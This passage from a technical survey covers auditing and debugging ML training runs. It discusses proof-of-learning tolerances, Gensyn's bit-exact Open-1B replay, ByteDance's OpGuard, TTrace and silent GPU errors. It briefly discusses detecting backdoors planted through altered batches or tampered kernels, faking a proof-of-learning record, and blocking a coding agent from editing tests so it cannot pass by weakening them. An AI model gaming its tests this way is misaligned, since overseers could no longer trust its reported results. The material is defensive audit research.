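Jia and colleagues expressed the error of honest reruns as a fraction of an upper limit, the distance between models with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and batches. For a 20-layer image classifier, the error was 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time, but 0.955 when they repeated the whole run with the same initial weights and batches. An honest rebuild ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, which left hardly any room to set a tolerance that would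 separate the two. Deterministic kernels lowered the error to 0.569, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. Saving the weights about once per epoch, as many developers already do, also kept the error well below the limit.

Later work, which Srivastava and colleagues cite, found that a developer could produce a record that satisfied the tolerance without training honestly. Proof-of-learning is therefore no longer enough to guard against a dishonest developer, but its measurements still show why short segments are easier to compare than whole runs.

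A recent successor measures the error against the distance that the weights travel during the segment. In Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, it is:

error = (distance from rerun end to logged end) ÷ (distance from start to rerun end)

An error of 0 means the rerun reproduced the segment exactly, and an error of 1 means it missed by as much as the weights had moved. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a model, reruns segments of that training, and takes ten times the largest error or 0.0001, whichever is greater.

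Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on small networks with up to about 500,000 weights, checking ten random segments of 50 steps in each run. It rejected every run in which they had altered the gradients or corrupted some of the training data, because these changes affected every segment. It was less reliable when part of the training had never taken place. If a share s of the segments is false, the chance that k random draws miss them all is at most about (1 − s)ᵏ. With a tenth of the segments false and ten draws, that is 35 percent. In the experiments, 31 to 49 percent of such runs passed. Checking 29 segments would lower the calculated chance to below 5 percent.

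The tolerance depended heavily on the kernels. Some kernels used for image networks did not repeat exactly, and the resulting tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one run, a segment with only 35 genuine steps out of 50 passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. The segment check also rejected about 3 percent of honest runs of this kind. A segment that can be replayed exactly needs no tolerance. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

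### Whether weight distance would reveal an altered toolchain

After a full run, a large weight distance is almost useless for judging the toolchain. A harmless change in the order of addition and a kernel with the wrong formula can both leave the final weights about as far apart as those of unrelated models. A very small distance would be informative, because independently trained models don't end up close together by chance, but it would not rule out a small, deliberate edit to the finished weights.

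An auditor is much more likely to detect a fault by rerunning a short segment. Suppose a faulty kernel makes every weight update 1 percent too large. If the auditor reruns a segment with a correct kernel, the result will differ from the logged weights by roughly 1 percent of the distance the weights moved, an error of about 0.01. The auditor would catch the fault with a tolerance of 0.0001 but miss it with one of 0.05. Because the fault affects every step, the auditor could find it in almost any segment.

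A fault that occurs only once is harder to catch. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of sampling any particular segment was between 1.5 and 12 percent. This matters for backdoors because a few data points can be enough to plant one.

To make a shared fault less likely, the auditor can rerun the segment on another vendor's chips and libraries, but must set the tolerance from honest reruns across the two toolchains. The results from Liu and colleagues suggest setting separate tolerances for different stages of training. Applying a stable checkpoint's tolerance at a sensitive one could lead the auditor to reject honest work, and the reverse could let a real fault pass. Shorter segments reduce this problem but require the developer to save more checkpoints.

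## Open-1B: a training run that can be replayed to the exact bit

Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026. Auditors can repeat any step of its training to the last bit on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor, so they don't need to allow for small numerical differences. To make this possible, Gensyn's team also had to control how every chip rounds and in what order it adds, because openness alone doesn't guarantee identical weights. Hatta points out that the top class of the Model Openness Framework asks developers to release 17 components, including the raw data and intermediate checkpoints, and that someone who rebuilds a model from all of them may still get different weights.

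### One convention for every chip

RepOps, Gensyn's library of numerical operations, follows a single convention wherever chips normally differ, even on chips that would run faster without it. It adds the terms of every sum in a fixed order. For a × b + c, it always rounds the product before adding c. With three significant digits, for example, RepOps computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 as 0, because it first rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02. A chip that rounds only at the end gets 0.0001.

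RepOps also makes NVIDIA's chips and ordinary processors replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, as Apple's GPUs do. Donaghy and colleagues describe this as a general approach to getting the same bits on a set of machines, in which every machine adopts the behavior of the least capable one.

Random numbers needed a different kind of generator. An ordinary generator computes each number from its previous state, so the result depends on how many numbers the program has already drawn and how the chip divided the work. RepOps computes each number from its position:

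number at position i = f(seed, i)

Any device can work out the millionth number without drawing the ones before it, and the number of parallel threads makes no difference.

### The same batches for a cluster of any size

A replay also needs the same text in the same order. Most data loaders repeat their order only if the number of GPUs stays the same. Open-1B's loader defines one stream of text for the whole run, then divides it among the GPUs.

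Three random generators determine the stream. The first chooses which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. The second shuffles the files within each source, and the third shuffles the documents within each file. Their starting values depend only on the seed and fixed facts about the data. Python's built-in hash of a source's name can change each time the program starts, so the team used a standard hash function that always gives the same value for the same name.

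The loader joins the documents and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions. Windows and GPUs are numbered from zero, and in a cluster of R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 130 goes to GPU 34 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 10 in a cluster of 24, but its contents are the same. An auditor with one device processes all the windows on it.

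### Adding up the gradients of 48 GPUs

Open-1B was trained on six machines with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. During the main phase, each step used 4.7 million tokens, split into 288 small batches, six per GPU. Every GPU added up the gradients from its six batches, the eight GPUs in each machine combined their totals, and then the six machines combined theirs.

NVIDIA's communication library chooses the order of these additions to suit the network. When the same numbers are added on a single device, the result agrees with the library's to about one part in a hundred billion, but not bit for bit. The team therefore split the work within each node into two parts. The GPUs first exchange their numbers without doing any arithmetic, and then each GPU adds what it received in a fixed order. Across nodes, the totals combine in pairs:

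((n₁ + n₂) + (n₃ + n₄)) + (n₅ + n₆)

Even averaging caused mismatches between hardware. An ordinary processor divides by 6, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, and the two answers can differ in the last digit. To avoid this, Open-1B's code multiplies on all hardware.

### Replaying one step

To check a step, an auditor's program imitates the whole cluster on one device:

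1. It loads the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data stream.
2. It takes the place of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, rebuilds that GPU's batches, and computes and adds their gradients.
3. It keeps a running total for each node and averages it after the eighth GPU.
4. It combines the node totals in the same pairs as the cluster did and averages them.
5. It runs the optimizer to get the new weights.
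6. It compares the result with the hash that Gensyn published for that step.

The original hashes cover each GPU's batches, gradients, weights and optimizer state. Steps 2 to 4 depend on the number of GPUs and nodes, so the cluster's layout is effectively part of the recipe. To save memory, the program adds each pair of node totals as soon as both are ready and moves waiting totals to disk.

The team used the same check during training. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the team compared the hashes from both passes to confirm that the restart had worked.

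### Dividing the audit among many people

On one node, Open-1B's code processed about 5,300 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a main-phase step and 2.4 years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore proposes that many independent auditors check different steps and together cover the full run.

The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who wants to check a step between two checkpoints must also replay the steps before it, starting from the earlier checkpoint. The checkpoints divide the run into about 810 stretches, and replaying one from the main phase takes an H100 roughly a day. If the developer had altered one step, auditors who picked stretches at random would need about 2,400 replays for a 95 percent chance of finding it, while auditors who divided the stretches among themselves could check them all with about 810.

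*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced RepOps, describes how a referee who lacks the computing power to repeat the training can decide whom to believe when two parties report different results. Both parties send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs. The parties then rerun the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often, until they find the first step on which they disagree. A similar search within that step finds a single disputed operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and the referee computes only that.

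This procedure identifies the correct result if at least one party is honest and everyone uses reproducible operations. If every party is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result. A shared audit has the same weakness, because a false report that a step matched will go unchallenged unless someone else replays that step.

### The price of exact bits

The run took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were active training. To measure the drawbacks of bitwise reproducibility, the team also trained the same architecture on the same data stream with ordinary PyTorch, in a common 16-bit format. Most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers, partly because the 16-bit version of RepOps was even slower.

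| Version | Tokens per second, one node | Tokens per second, six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The 16-bit version of RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one node. The 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower on one node and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed on six nodes because PyTorch lost more of its speed to the slow connections between them, so the slowdown would probably be larger on a cluster with a faster network.

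The actual run, which included hashing, was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch, which would have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days. The usual figure of "about five times slower" excludes hashing, which took about six seconds per step, or 21 percent of the time on six nodes. The team expects to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

These slowdowns are much larger than those in the first RepOps paper, where Arun and colleagues reported that training a Llama model with a billion weights on one GPU took about 60 percent longer, and large matrix multiplications less than 30 percent longer. One likely reason is that Open-1B's team compared RepOps with a highly optimized version of PyTorch. Such code runs very fast on NVIDIA's tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, but these circuits add numbers in a hardware-specific way.

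The extra cost also affected the model's quality, because Gensyn could afford only a tenth of the 4 trillion training tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 percent for OLMo 2 1B. It scored 19 points lower on HellaSwag but higher on a set of school science questions. The difference in training data makes the comparison a poor test of whether RepOps itself harms a model.

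### Other ways to get identical bits

An earlier method left each GPU's order of addition unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic with rounding didn't stop the drift between GPUs, but that adding a log of rounding decisions did. Suppose the computers round to one decimal place, and the trainer's GPU gets 0.249 while the auditor's gets 0.251. Ordinary rounding turns these into 0.2 and 0.3. If the trainer has logged "down", the auditor also rounds down and gets 0.2.

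The trainer logs the rounding direction only for results near the halfway point between two rounded values. Logging it for every result could cause errors. If the trainer got 0.301 and the auditor got 0.299, both would round to 0.3, but an auditor who followed the logged direction, "down", would get 0.2.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and for a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Log size is the main obstacle at larger scale. The language model's compressed log was about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. If the log grew in proportion to the tokens, the same small model would produce about 180 gigabytes per step at Open-1B's main batch size. The logs also give a dishonest trainer a little freedom, because the auditor copies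 some of the trainer's choices from them. The researchers think this freedom is too limited to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

RepDL, the Microsoft library by Xie and colleagues, is closer to RepOps. It fixes the order of addition and computes basic functions such as logarithms with correct rounding, meaning the result is the exact answer rounded once. Programmers can use it in place of PyTorch's usual operations, but it supports only 32-bit numbers. Xie and colleagues describe the slowdown as mild but give no measurements. RepDL rounds once when computing a × b + c, while RepOps rounds twice, so the two libraries can produce different results even though each gives the same bits on every chip.

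A third approach leaves the developer's software unchanged and puts the extra work on the auditor. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (*Hawkeye*, 2026) worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores round by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. In one test, two large numbers canceled out, leaving a tiny third number. The researchers shrank the third number until it vanished from the result, which showed how many binary digits the chip kept.

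The researchers found that Ampere-generation chips add the first eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The later Hopper generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. They built these rules into a program for ordinary processors, and its results matched the chips' on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

This adds no overhead for the developer, but the auditor's work is slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple processor, whereas an H100 at full speed would need less than a thousandth of a second. At the Apple processor's speed, replaying one main-phase step of Open-1B would take months. Hawkeye is therefore more useful for spot checks of single multiplications. It does not yet cover attention, complete models or chips from other vendors.

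Many developers need identical bits only on their own hardware, which adds much less overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models, describes deterministic kernels for training and running the models. Threads used to add gradients to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Now each of the GPU's processing units has its own total, and the kernels add these totals in a fixed order. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's closed matrix library, cuBLAS, with its own, so that a token's result doesn't depend on its position in a batch.

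DeepSeek calls the overhead "minimal" and uses determinism mainly to trace hardware faults, software bugs and sudden jumps in the loss. It doesn't claim that different kinds of chip give the same bits. Cankaya found that running a finished model gave identical bits without special kernels, as long as the chip type, software, number format and division of work stayed the same.

Adding numbers in a fixed order may also come to slow computation less. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, changed a GPU compiler so that it always adds numbers in the same balanced tree. On two types of NVIDIA GPU, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10 percent of the speed they reached with a free order. These tests covered single kernels on one vendor's chips, so they don't show that Open-1B could have trained at nearly full speed.

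### What a replay detects

For Open-1B, the run-to-run spread is zero, which makes a replay a much stronger test than proof-of-learning.

If the developer secretly added a few documents to one batch to plant a backdoor, the gradients for that step would change, and so would the weights after it. An auditor who replayed the step with the declared data would get a different hash. The developer couldn't hide this by training honestly afterward. Later steps would start from the altered weights and match when replayed, but the altered step still wouldn't. An auditor could also detect skipped steps, changed settings or edits to the finished weights by replaying the affected part of the run.

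A replay on other hardware can also reveal accidental faults. If one of the cluster's GPUs had made a calculation error, a working device would not reproduce it. Likewise, a replay on an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor would not reproduce a mistake that exists only in the NVIDIA version of a RepOps kernel.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong. The auditor's chip may be faulty, or its software may have changed. Yang and colleagues note that some graphics drivers translate a kernel into machine code only when the program loads it, so a driver update can change the bits even if the program stays the same. Other auditors would have to repeat the step before anyone could draw a conclusion.

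The audit does not detect harmful material in the declared data. Open-1B's data mix contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and about 80 percent of its tokens are web text. The team relied mostly on filtering by the collections' creators. If someone had posted text on a public website to create a backdoor in models trained on it, and that text had survived the filtering, every auditor would train on it and still get the published hash. The audit establishes exactly which text went into the model, which helps anyone investigating suspicious behavior later, but people still have to find the harmful documents.

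### Faults that every auditor repeats

One of the team's earlier training runs had a fault that exact replay would miss. In an attention layer, which lets a model use information from earlier tokens, the model compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens. The kernel that calculated the gradients for this layer returned a zero gradient for every query. The program kept running, and a nearby scaling weight grew steadily to compensate.

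The first visible sign was a slow rise in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, which began after about 116 billion tokens. The team found and corrected the faulty kernel, and also removed the scaling weight from the model's design. An auditor who had replayed any step of the earlier run with the faulty kernel would have obtained the same zeros, the same new weights and the same hash.

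Another problem came from the training method. At first, the optimizer adjusted the spacing between the levels of the 8-bit format along with the weights. The spacing drifted, and after about 2,000 steps the gradient norm in the first part of the model rose above 1,000, while the other parts trained normally. The team replaced suspected components one after another, and the problem disappeared when they swapped the 8-bit layers for 16-bit ones. Exact repetition makes this kind of search easier because chance differences don't obscure the effect of each replacement. But the team again started looking because of unusual gradients, not a failed comparison.

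Auditors all share the RepOps library, not just individual kernels. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary" in their conclusion, although they also list it among the things they provide. If someone had altered RepOps, the alteration could affect the original training and every replay. Diverse double-compiling requires the library's source code and would miss a mistake in that code.

An independently written library would be a better check on such mistakes. DeepSeek's engineers can set up kernels from their new compiler to match handwritten versions bit for bit, so a difference between the two can reveal an error in either. Yang and colleagues worked out cuBLAS's order of addition from the outside and wrote their own kernels to match it. Their results agreed with cuBLAS bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU, except where cuBLAS had a logical bug, which a replay using cuBLAS both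 times would have repeated.

The Open-1B paper includes no such second library. RepDL can't serve as one, because its different rounding convention and 32-bit format would change the bits even if both libraries were correct. The closest substitute is the team's PyTorch comparison run, which had the same architecture, recipe and data order. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss differed from Open-1B's by about 0.2. The two runs differed in number format as well as library, so the gap could come from 8-bit rounding, a mistake in a RepOps kernel, or both.

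## ByteDance's OpGuard: exact and approximate comparison of two training runs

When two training runs end with different losses, engineers can trace the difference to the operation that caused it by comparing the numbers inside the model during training and finding the first mismatch. OpGuard, a debugging system that ByteDance and the University of Michigan presented in July 2026, requires those numbers to match exactly, while TTrace lets them differ within a tolerance. Both have found real faults, but some that OpGuard found were too small to detect with a tolerance.

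### Three levels of agreement

Zhou and colleagues describe three levels of agreement between runs: functional equivalence, numerical closeness and bitwise equivalence. Engineers check the last two by comparing tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass from one operation to the next.

OpGuard applies the bitwise standard to intermediate results. Both runs start from the same weights and read the same data, so no earlier drift separates them. Each run passes through a sequence of comparison points, where OpGuard records which operation ran and what went in and came out. It then pairs the points at which both runs performed the same operation, keeping them in order:

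(a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂), (a₃, b₃), …

Bitwise alignment is the longest stretch of pairs, counted from the start, in which every pair matches exactly. If the stretch contains k pairs, then:

tensors at aᵢ = tensors at bᵢ in every bit, for i = 1, 2, …, k

Engineers start looking for the cause at pair k + 1, the first mismatch. Later mismatches are less useful because one wrong number affects every number computed from it.

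### Removing harmless differences

Harmless differences between runs would make an exact comparison useless, so OpGuard first fixes the choices that change the arithmetic but not the intended result. It gives both runs the same random numbers and the same batches in the same order. It uses deterministic library kernels, turns off the timing tests that pick the fastest kernel, and fixes the order in which GPUs combine their partial sums. When a run resumes from a checkpoint, OpGuard restores the weights, the optimizer's state, the random generators' states and the position in the data.

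The order of addition also changes when engineers split a matrix multiplication among more or fewer GPUs. To compare two runs that split it differently, OpGuard can make every GPU carry out the whole multiplication.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, found that this kind of determinism changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 percent. Open-1B was much slower because its results also had to match bit for bit on other kinds of chip.

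OpGuard does not control custom kernels or the timing of threads. Zhou and colleagues argue that a correct kernel must give the same bits whatever order its threads finish in, and they treat any variation as a sign of a fault. Many engineers are less strict. A custom kernel that adds numbers in a varying order would fail Zhou and colleagues' test, but it may be accurate enough for training.

The two programs can differ as long as they implement the same computation. ByteDance's engineers have aligned runs several code changes apart, runs with different memory-saving options, and runs on different training frameworks.

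### Comparison points and fingerprints

OpGuard compares the two runs at operations that every version of the model has to perform, such as a normalization or an attention block. Comparing the runs only once per step would be too coarse to locate a fault, while comparing every temporary array would raise false alarms because different software versions create different ones. OpGuard finds these operations by running both programs for a few steps and tracing which lines of the model's code start work on the GPU.

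Saving every tensor in full would make training about 3,000 times slower. Instead, OpGuard reduces each tensor to a 32-bit fingerprint with XOR, an operation that treats each binary digit separately. The result has a 1 wherever an odd number of the inputs have a 1, and a 0 everywhere else. For three short numbers:

0110 XOR 0011 XOR 1000 = 1101

If a fault changes 0011 to 0010, the fingerprint becomes 1100. Any single changed bit alters the fingerprint, however little it affects the value. In tests, corrupting one or two rows of a tensor was enough to change the XOR fingerprint, while it often took tens or hundreds of corrupted rows to change a sum or an average.

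XOR ignores order, so swapping two rows leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and two identical errors cancel out. Zhou and colleagues encountered such a cancellation once, in a model with two identical embedding tables. For random errors, the chance of a false match is about one in four billion, which is low enough for accidents, but XOR doesn't prevent someone from deliberately producing a matching fingerprint. An auditor who suspects tampering would need a cryptographic hash, which takes longer to compute.

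### Finding the first mismatch

The two lists of fingerprints rarely match one to one, because one run may merge two operations into a single kernel or perform independent operations in a different order. Suppose one run records A, B, C and D, and the other merges B with C. OpGuard pairs A with A and D with D, and leaves the rest unpaired. If B has a fault, the first mismatch appears at D, which is still close to the cause.

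For long lists, OpGuard uses distinctive operations that appear in both runs as anchors, then searches for the best pairing of the operations between each anchor and the next. In nine pairs of real runs, up to 7.4 percent of the recorded operations had no match in the other run, but OpGuard still found the expected first mismatch in every pair. When two fingerprints differ, it compares the full tensors byte by byte to confirm the mismatch. It then shows engineers the operation, the GPU and the line of code.

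### The fault at step 3,080

ByteDance was using about a thousand GPUs to train a model that handles images and text. After more than 3,000 steps, unusual behavior in the gradient norm triggered an alert. Engineers spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and swapping kernels, but made no progress. The symptoms kept appearing at different steps and in different layers.

The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which thread reaches a piece of memory first. It affected the kernel that calculates gradients for the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. The race occurred only with rare combinations of tokens and corrupted a few numbers on one GPU.

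A comparison with a correct run shows how the error spread:

1. In step 3,080, the model made its predictions, and the two runs had exactly the same loss.
2. Later in that step, the embedding kernel produced a few wrong gradients. The gradient norms still matched, because the errors were too small to affect them.
3. The optimizer used the wrong gradients to update the embedding table.
4. In step 3,081, the model read the wrong weights, and the two losses differed by about 0.00001. The error then passed to the GPUs that shared the calculation and to later layers.

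The loss was around 4.5 at the time, so the first visible difference was about two parts in a million. Meta's 0.3 percent standard for comparing chips would have allowed a difference more than a thousand times as large. By the time the loss curves had clearly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers.

The fault was in the gradient calculation of one step, but the symptoms appeared in the prediction part of the next, where the engineers had been searching. When the same fault returned in a later run, near step 1,535, they used an early version of OpGuard. It did not yet cover the faulty kernel, so it reported the first operation that read the corrupted weights. The engineers then needed only a one-line change and one more test to identify the kernel, whose bug had been in PyTorch for seven years.

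### Results at ByteDance

Engineers brought 20 production faults to OpGuard after simpler methods had failed. In every case, the first mismatch was in the faulty operation or in the next one to use its output. For the 11 faults with reliable records, finding the cause by hand had taken between 4 hours and 14 days, while OpGuard took between 5 and 30 minutes. This comparison favors OpGuard because its times include only reading and confirming its report, not repeating the training.

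Zhou and colleagues also tested OpGuard on ten faults from open-source frameworks, and it located eight precisely. On a new model, engineers typically saw 2 to 10 harmless mismatches, for example in unused padding. After they filtered these out, none of the 20 production cases produced a false alarm.

Some of the 20 faults were not mistakes in the usual sense. In one case, two versions of an optimizer accumulated numbers differently, and in another, the network's layout changed the order in which GPUs combined their sums. An exact comparison finds where two runs diverge, but engineers still have to decide whether either run is wrong.

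The overhead depends on how many operations OpGuard checks:

| Method | Training time compared with normal |
|---|---|
| OpGuard, online check for defective chips | 1.00 to 1.01 times |
| OpGuard, trusted mode | about 1.25 to 1.45 times |
| OpGuard, full mode | about 1.8 to 1.95 times |
| A tracer that repeatedly makes the GPUs wait | about 3.75 times |
| Saving every tensor | about 3,000 times |

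In trusted mode, OpGuard does not check basic operations that engineers consider reliable, such as matrix multiplication. If someone altered one of these, the mismatch would appear at the next operation OpGuard checks.

### Chips that make silent errors

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines silent data corruption as hardware computing a wrong result without any explicit sign of failure. OpGuard's online mode looks for it by checking tensors where GPUs exchange data. OpGuard has found 21 affected machines, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. Engineers confirmed each case with further stress tests.

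One such error flipped a single bit and sent a token to the wrong part of a model. The program crashed about 30 operations later with a message about mismatched array shapes, which looked like a programming mistake. Engineers took 14 days to find the cause by hand.

General tests miss many of these chips because the errors depend on the kernel and the data. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs and report that synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent of such devices. Some GPUs failed every time engineers replayed the workload that had raised the alarm, while the rarest error appeared about once in 100 million replays. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects, and 40 percent emerged after about a year of use.

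In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues report 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a 10,000-GPU cluster would have one about every eight days. A long rebuild could therefore contain a hardware error even if its software and recipe were correct. Their detection system lengthened training by 0.86 percent.

### Why a tolerance hides some faults

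A single fixed tolerance for a whole model works poorly, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and different parts of the model use different number formats. *TTrace* instead estimates a tolerance for each tensor. The tool runs a trusted single-device program twice, the second time with inputs disturbed by about one rounding error, to measure how much rounding alone can change each tensor. It then flags any tensor in the multi-device run that differs from the same tensor in the trusted run by clearly more than that amount.

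It measures the difference between two tensors A and B as:

relative error = ‖A − B‖ ÷ ‖A‖

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of A's entries. In a correct program with L layers and a rounding error of ε, the expected difference is roughly proportional to L × ε.

This is far more sensitive than watching the loss. In one example, a bug in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, caused it to select the wrong embeddings when several GPUs shared the embedding table. The gap in the loss reached 3 percent only after 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. TTrace found the fault from a single step in 54 seconds. It also detected ten other known faults and three new ones in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, Transformer Engine. In the two faults the researchers examined most closely, the errors were about 100 times the size of a rounding error.

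Many of ByteDance's faults were much smaller. Zhou and colleagues tested TTrace on their 20 cases, and it flagged 11. Only four of the cases could run on a single GPU, so the researchers adapted the test for the others, using a deterministic multi-device run as the reference. The cases also came from OpGuard's own users, so the score is not a neutral ranking of the tools. TTrace missed faults because it treats any difference smaller than its estimate of rounding error as harmless, and some faults corrupted only a few numbers in a large tensor.

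Suppose a tensor A has a million entries, all equal to 1, so that ‖A‖ is 1,000. If a fault doubles one entry in B, the other run's copy, ‖A − B‖ is 1 and the relative error is 0.001. A common 16-bit format has a rounding error of about 0.004, so a tolerance of that size would hide the fault. It would hide even ten doubled entries, which would give a relative error of about 0.0032.

Comparing entries one by one would reveal the doubled entry, but it would miss a small error spread over many entries. One defective GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested made errors smaller than 0.001. The tolerance has to stay above the run-to-run spread, so lowering it still lets smaller faults pass.

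To find out which parts of OpGuard mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and counted how many of the 20 faults the system still located at exactly the same operation:

| Change to OpGuard | Faults located exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A tracer that makes the GPUs wait | 16 |
| A sum instead of the XOR fingerprint | 14 |
| No determinism controls, tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
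| No determinism controls, tolerance of 10⁻³ | 7 |
| Only 40 comparison points, chosen by hand | 2 |

The two tolerance tests also removed the determinism controls, so they don't isolate the effect of the tolerance. The drop from ten to seven is clearer evidence of that effect, because only the tolerance changed between those tests. The other four faults stopped occurring with the tracer that made the GPUs wait, because the delays changed the timing that had triggered them.

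A faulty kernel can push the weights in the same direction at every step, so its errors may do more harm than ordinary rounding even when each one is smaller. A single random error of that size may do no more harm than rounding, which is an argument for allowing a tolerance.

### Runs that OpGuard can't compare

OpGuard needs two runs that should produce the same bits. NVIDIA guarantees identical results from its matrix library only for the same software version and the same GPU design. Engineers rebuilding a model on another vendor's chips would have to standardize the arithmetic, as Open-1B's team did, or accept differences within a tolerance.

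The runs also have to receive the same inputs. In one open-source case, a new library version prepared the model's inputs incorrectly, so the runs already differed at the first operation that OpGuard could compare. OpGuard detected the difference, but the cause was in earlier code that the tool did not cover.

Engineers often repeat a large run on fewer machines to save money, but a replay without errors is weak evidence that the original run was sound. In one incident, an error appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the defective machine. A smaller run also changes the arithmetic. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 altered the loss more than a defective GPU did.

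Faults common to both runs are even harder to detect. In nine of the 20 production cases, the reference was another run of the same program. Comparing two such runs can reveal races and defective chips, because they don't produce the same error every time, but not a kernel that is always wrong, such as the faulty attention kernel in Open-1B's earlier run.

For the other 11 cases, engineers used a more independent reference: the same program with one setting changed, an older version, or a different training stack. These comparisons exposed mistakes that a rerun would have repeated, including a missing step in a memory-saving option and a validation routine that overwrote numbers needed for training. A second stack, such as Amazon's Plumbline, can reveal errors in more of the toolchain, but the two stacks may round differently.

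Even with an independent reference, a match covers only the inputs that both runs processed. If someone had altered a kernel to act only on a rare token sequence, the runs would agree until that sequence appeared. The embedding fault was accidental but behaved similarly, and no one noticed it for more than 3,000 steps.

### Building a new training engine to match an old one

Exact comparison can also guide the writing of new software. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write training engines from scratch, each for one model and one type of chip. The agent first had to reproduce an existing framework that the researchers trusted, their "golden reference". This was Megatron-LM, PyTorch or MindSpeed (a library for Huawei's chips).

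Before writing the engine, the agent runs the reference once and records its intermediate results, including gradients and optimizer states. For three of the engines, this produced between 359 and 522 tensors. The new engine must match every tensor with a maximum difference of zero. The system then blocks the agent from editing the recorded results or the tests, so it can't pass by weakening them.

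He and colleagues chose this standard over matching loss curves because similar curves can hide mistakes. Two errors may cancel each other out, or an unstable kernel may happen to work on an easy input. One engine that passed the exact test ran at about 80 percent of Megatron-LM's speed.

In the second stage, the agent may reorder additions and merge operations to make the engine faster, so the bits no longer match. The engine's loss must instead stay within the normal variation between runs, and the researchers also compare gradient norms and benchmark scores. The finished engines used the chips' computing power 4.7 to 33.2 percent more efficiently than the references.

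The evidence for this looser standard is mixed. After 48,000 steps of training a model with a billion weights, the new engine's loss was within 0.0001 of the reference's. Their average benchmark scores differed by 0.68 points, but the new engine's model scored 4.7 points lower on one reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on a programming test. For a smaller model, the final losses were 0.845 and 0.861, a gap of about 2 percent. With only one run of each engine, it is hard to tell whether ordinary variation or a fault caused such gaps.

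The exact stage has a different weakness, which is that it treats whatever the reference produces as correct. The new engine inherits the reference's order of addition, number formats and any mistakes that affect the recorded run. *TTrace* shows that this is a realistic concern, since three of the 14 faults it covers were in the latest releases of Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine. If Megatron-LM scaled a gradient incorrectly, an engine that scaled it correctly would fail the test, and the agent would have to copy the mistake to pass.

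Rewriting the framework doesn't make every part independent. The new engines for NVIDIA chips still use Transformer Engine, as Megatron-LM does, so a fault in that library could affect both. A hidden change in the reference that had no effect during the recorded run would not show up in the recorded tensors. The agent would have no reason to copy the change, but the exact match would not reveal it.

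## Matching loss curves: a second training stack and 61 faults found at Amazon

To match a reference exactly, a new training program must copy its arithmetic, including its mistakes. Engineers can avoid this by writing the second program independently, but the two programs then add and round differently, so their results need a looser comparison. Engineers often compare loss curves, which show how a model's prediction error changes during training. A loss curve reflects the whole pipeline, from the text to the optimizer, and is easy to record.

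Three different tests go by the name of checking the loss. Suppose a team trains a reference model and then rebuilds it three times, with these invented results:

| Run | Loss before training | Loss halfway | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 11.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Rebuild A | 11.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Rebuild B | 17.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Rebuild C | 11.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

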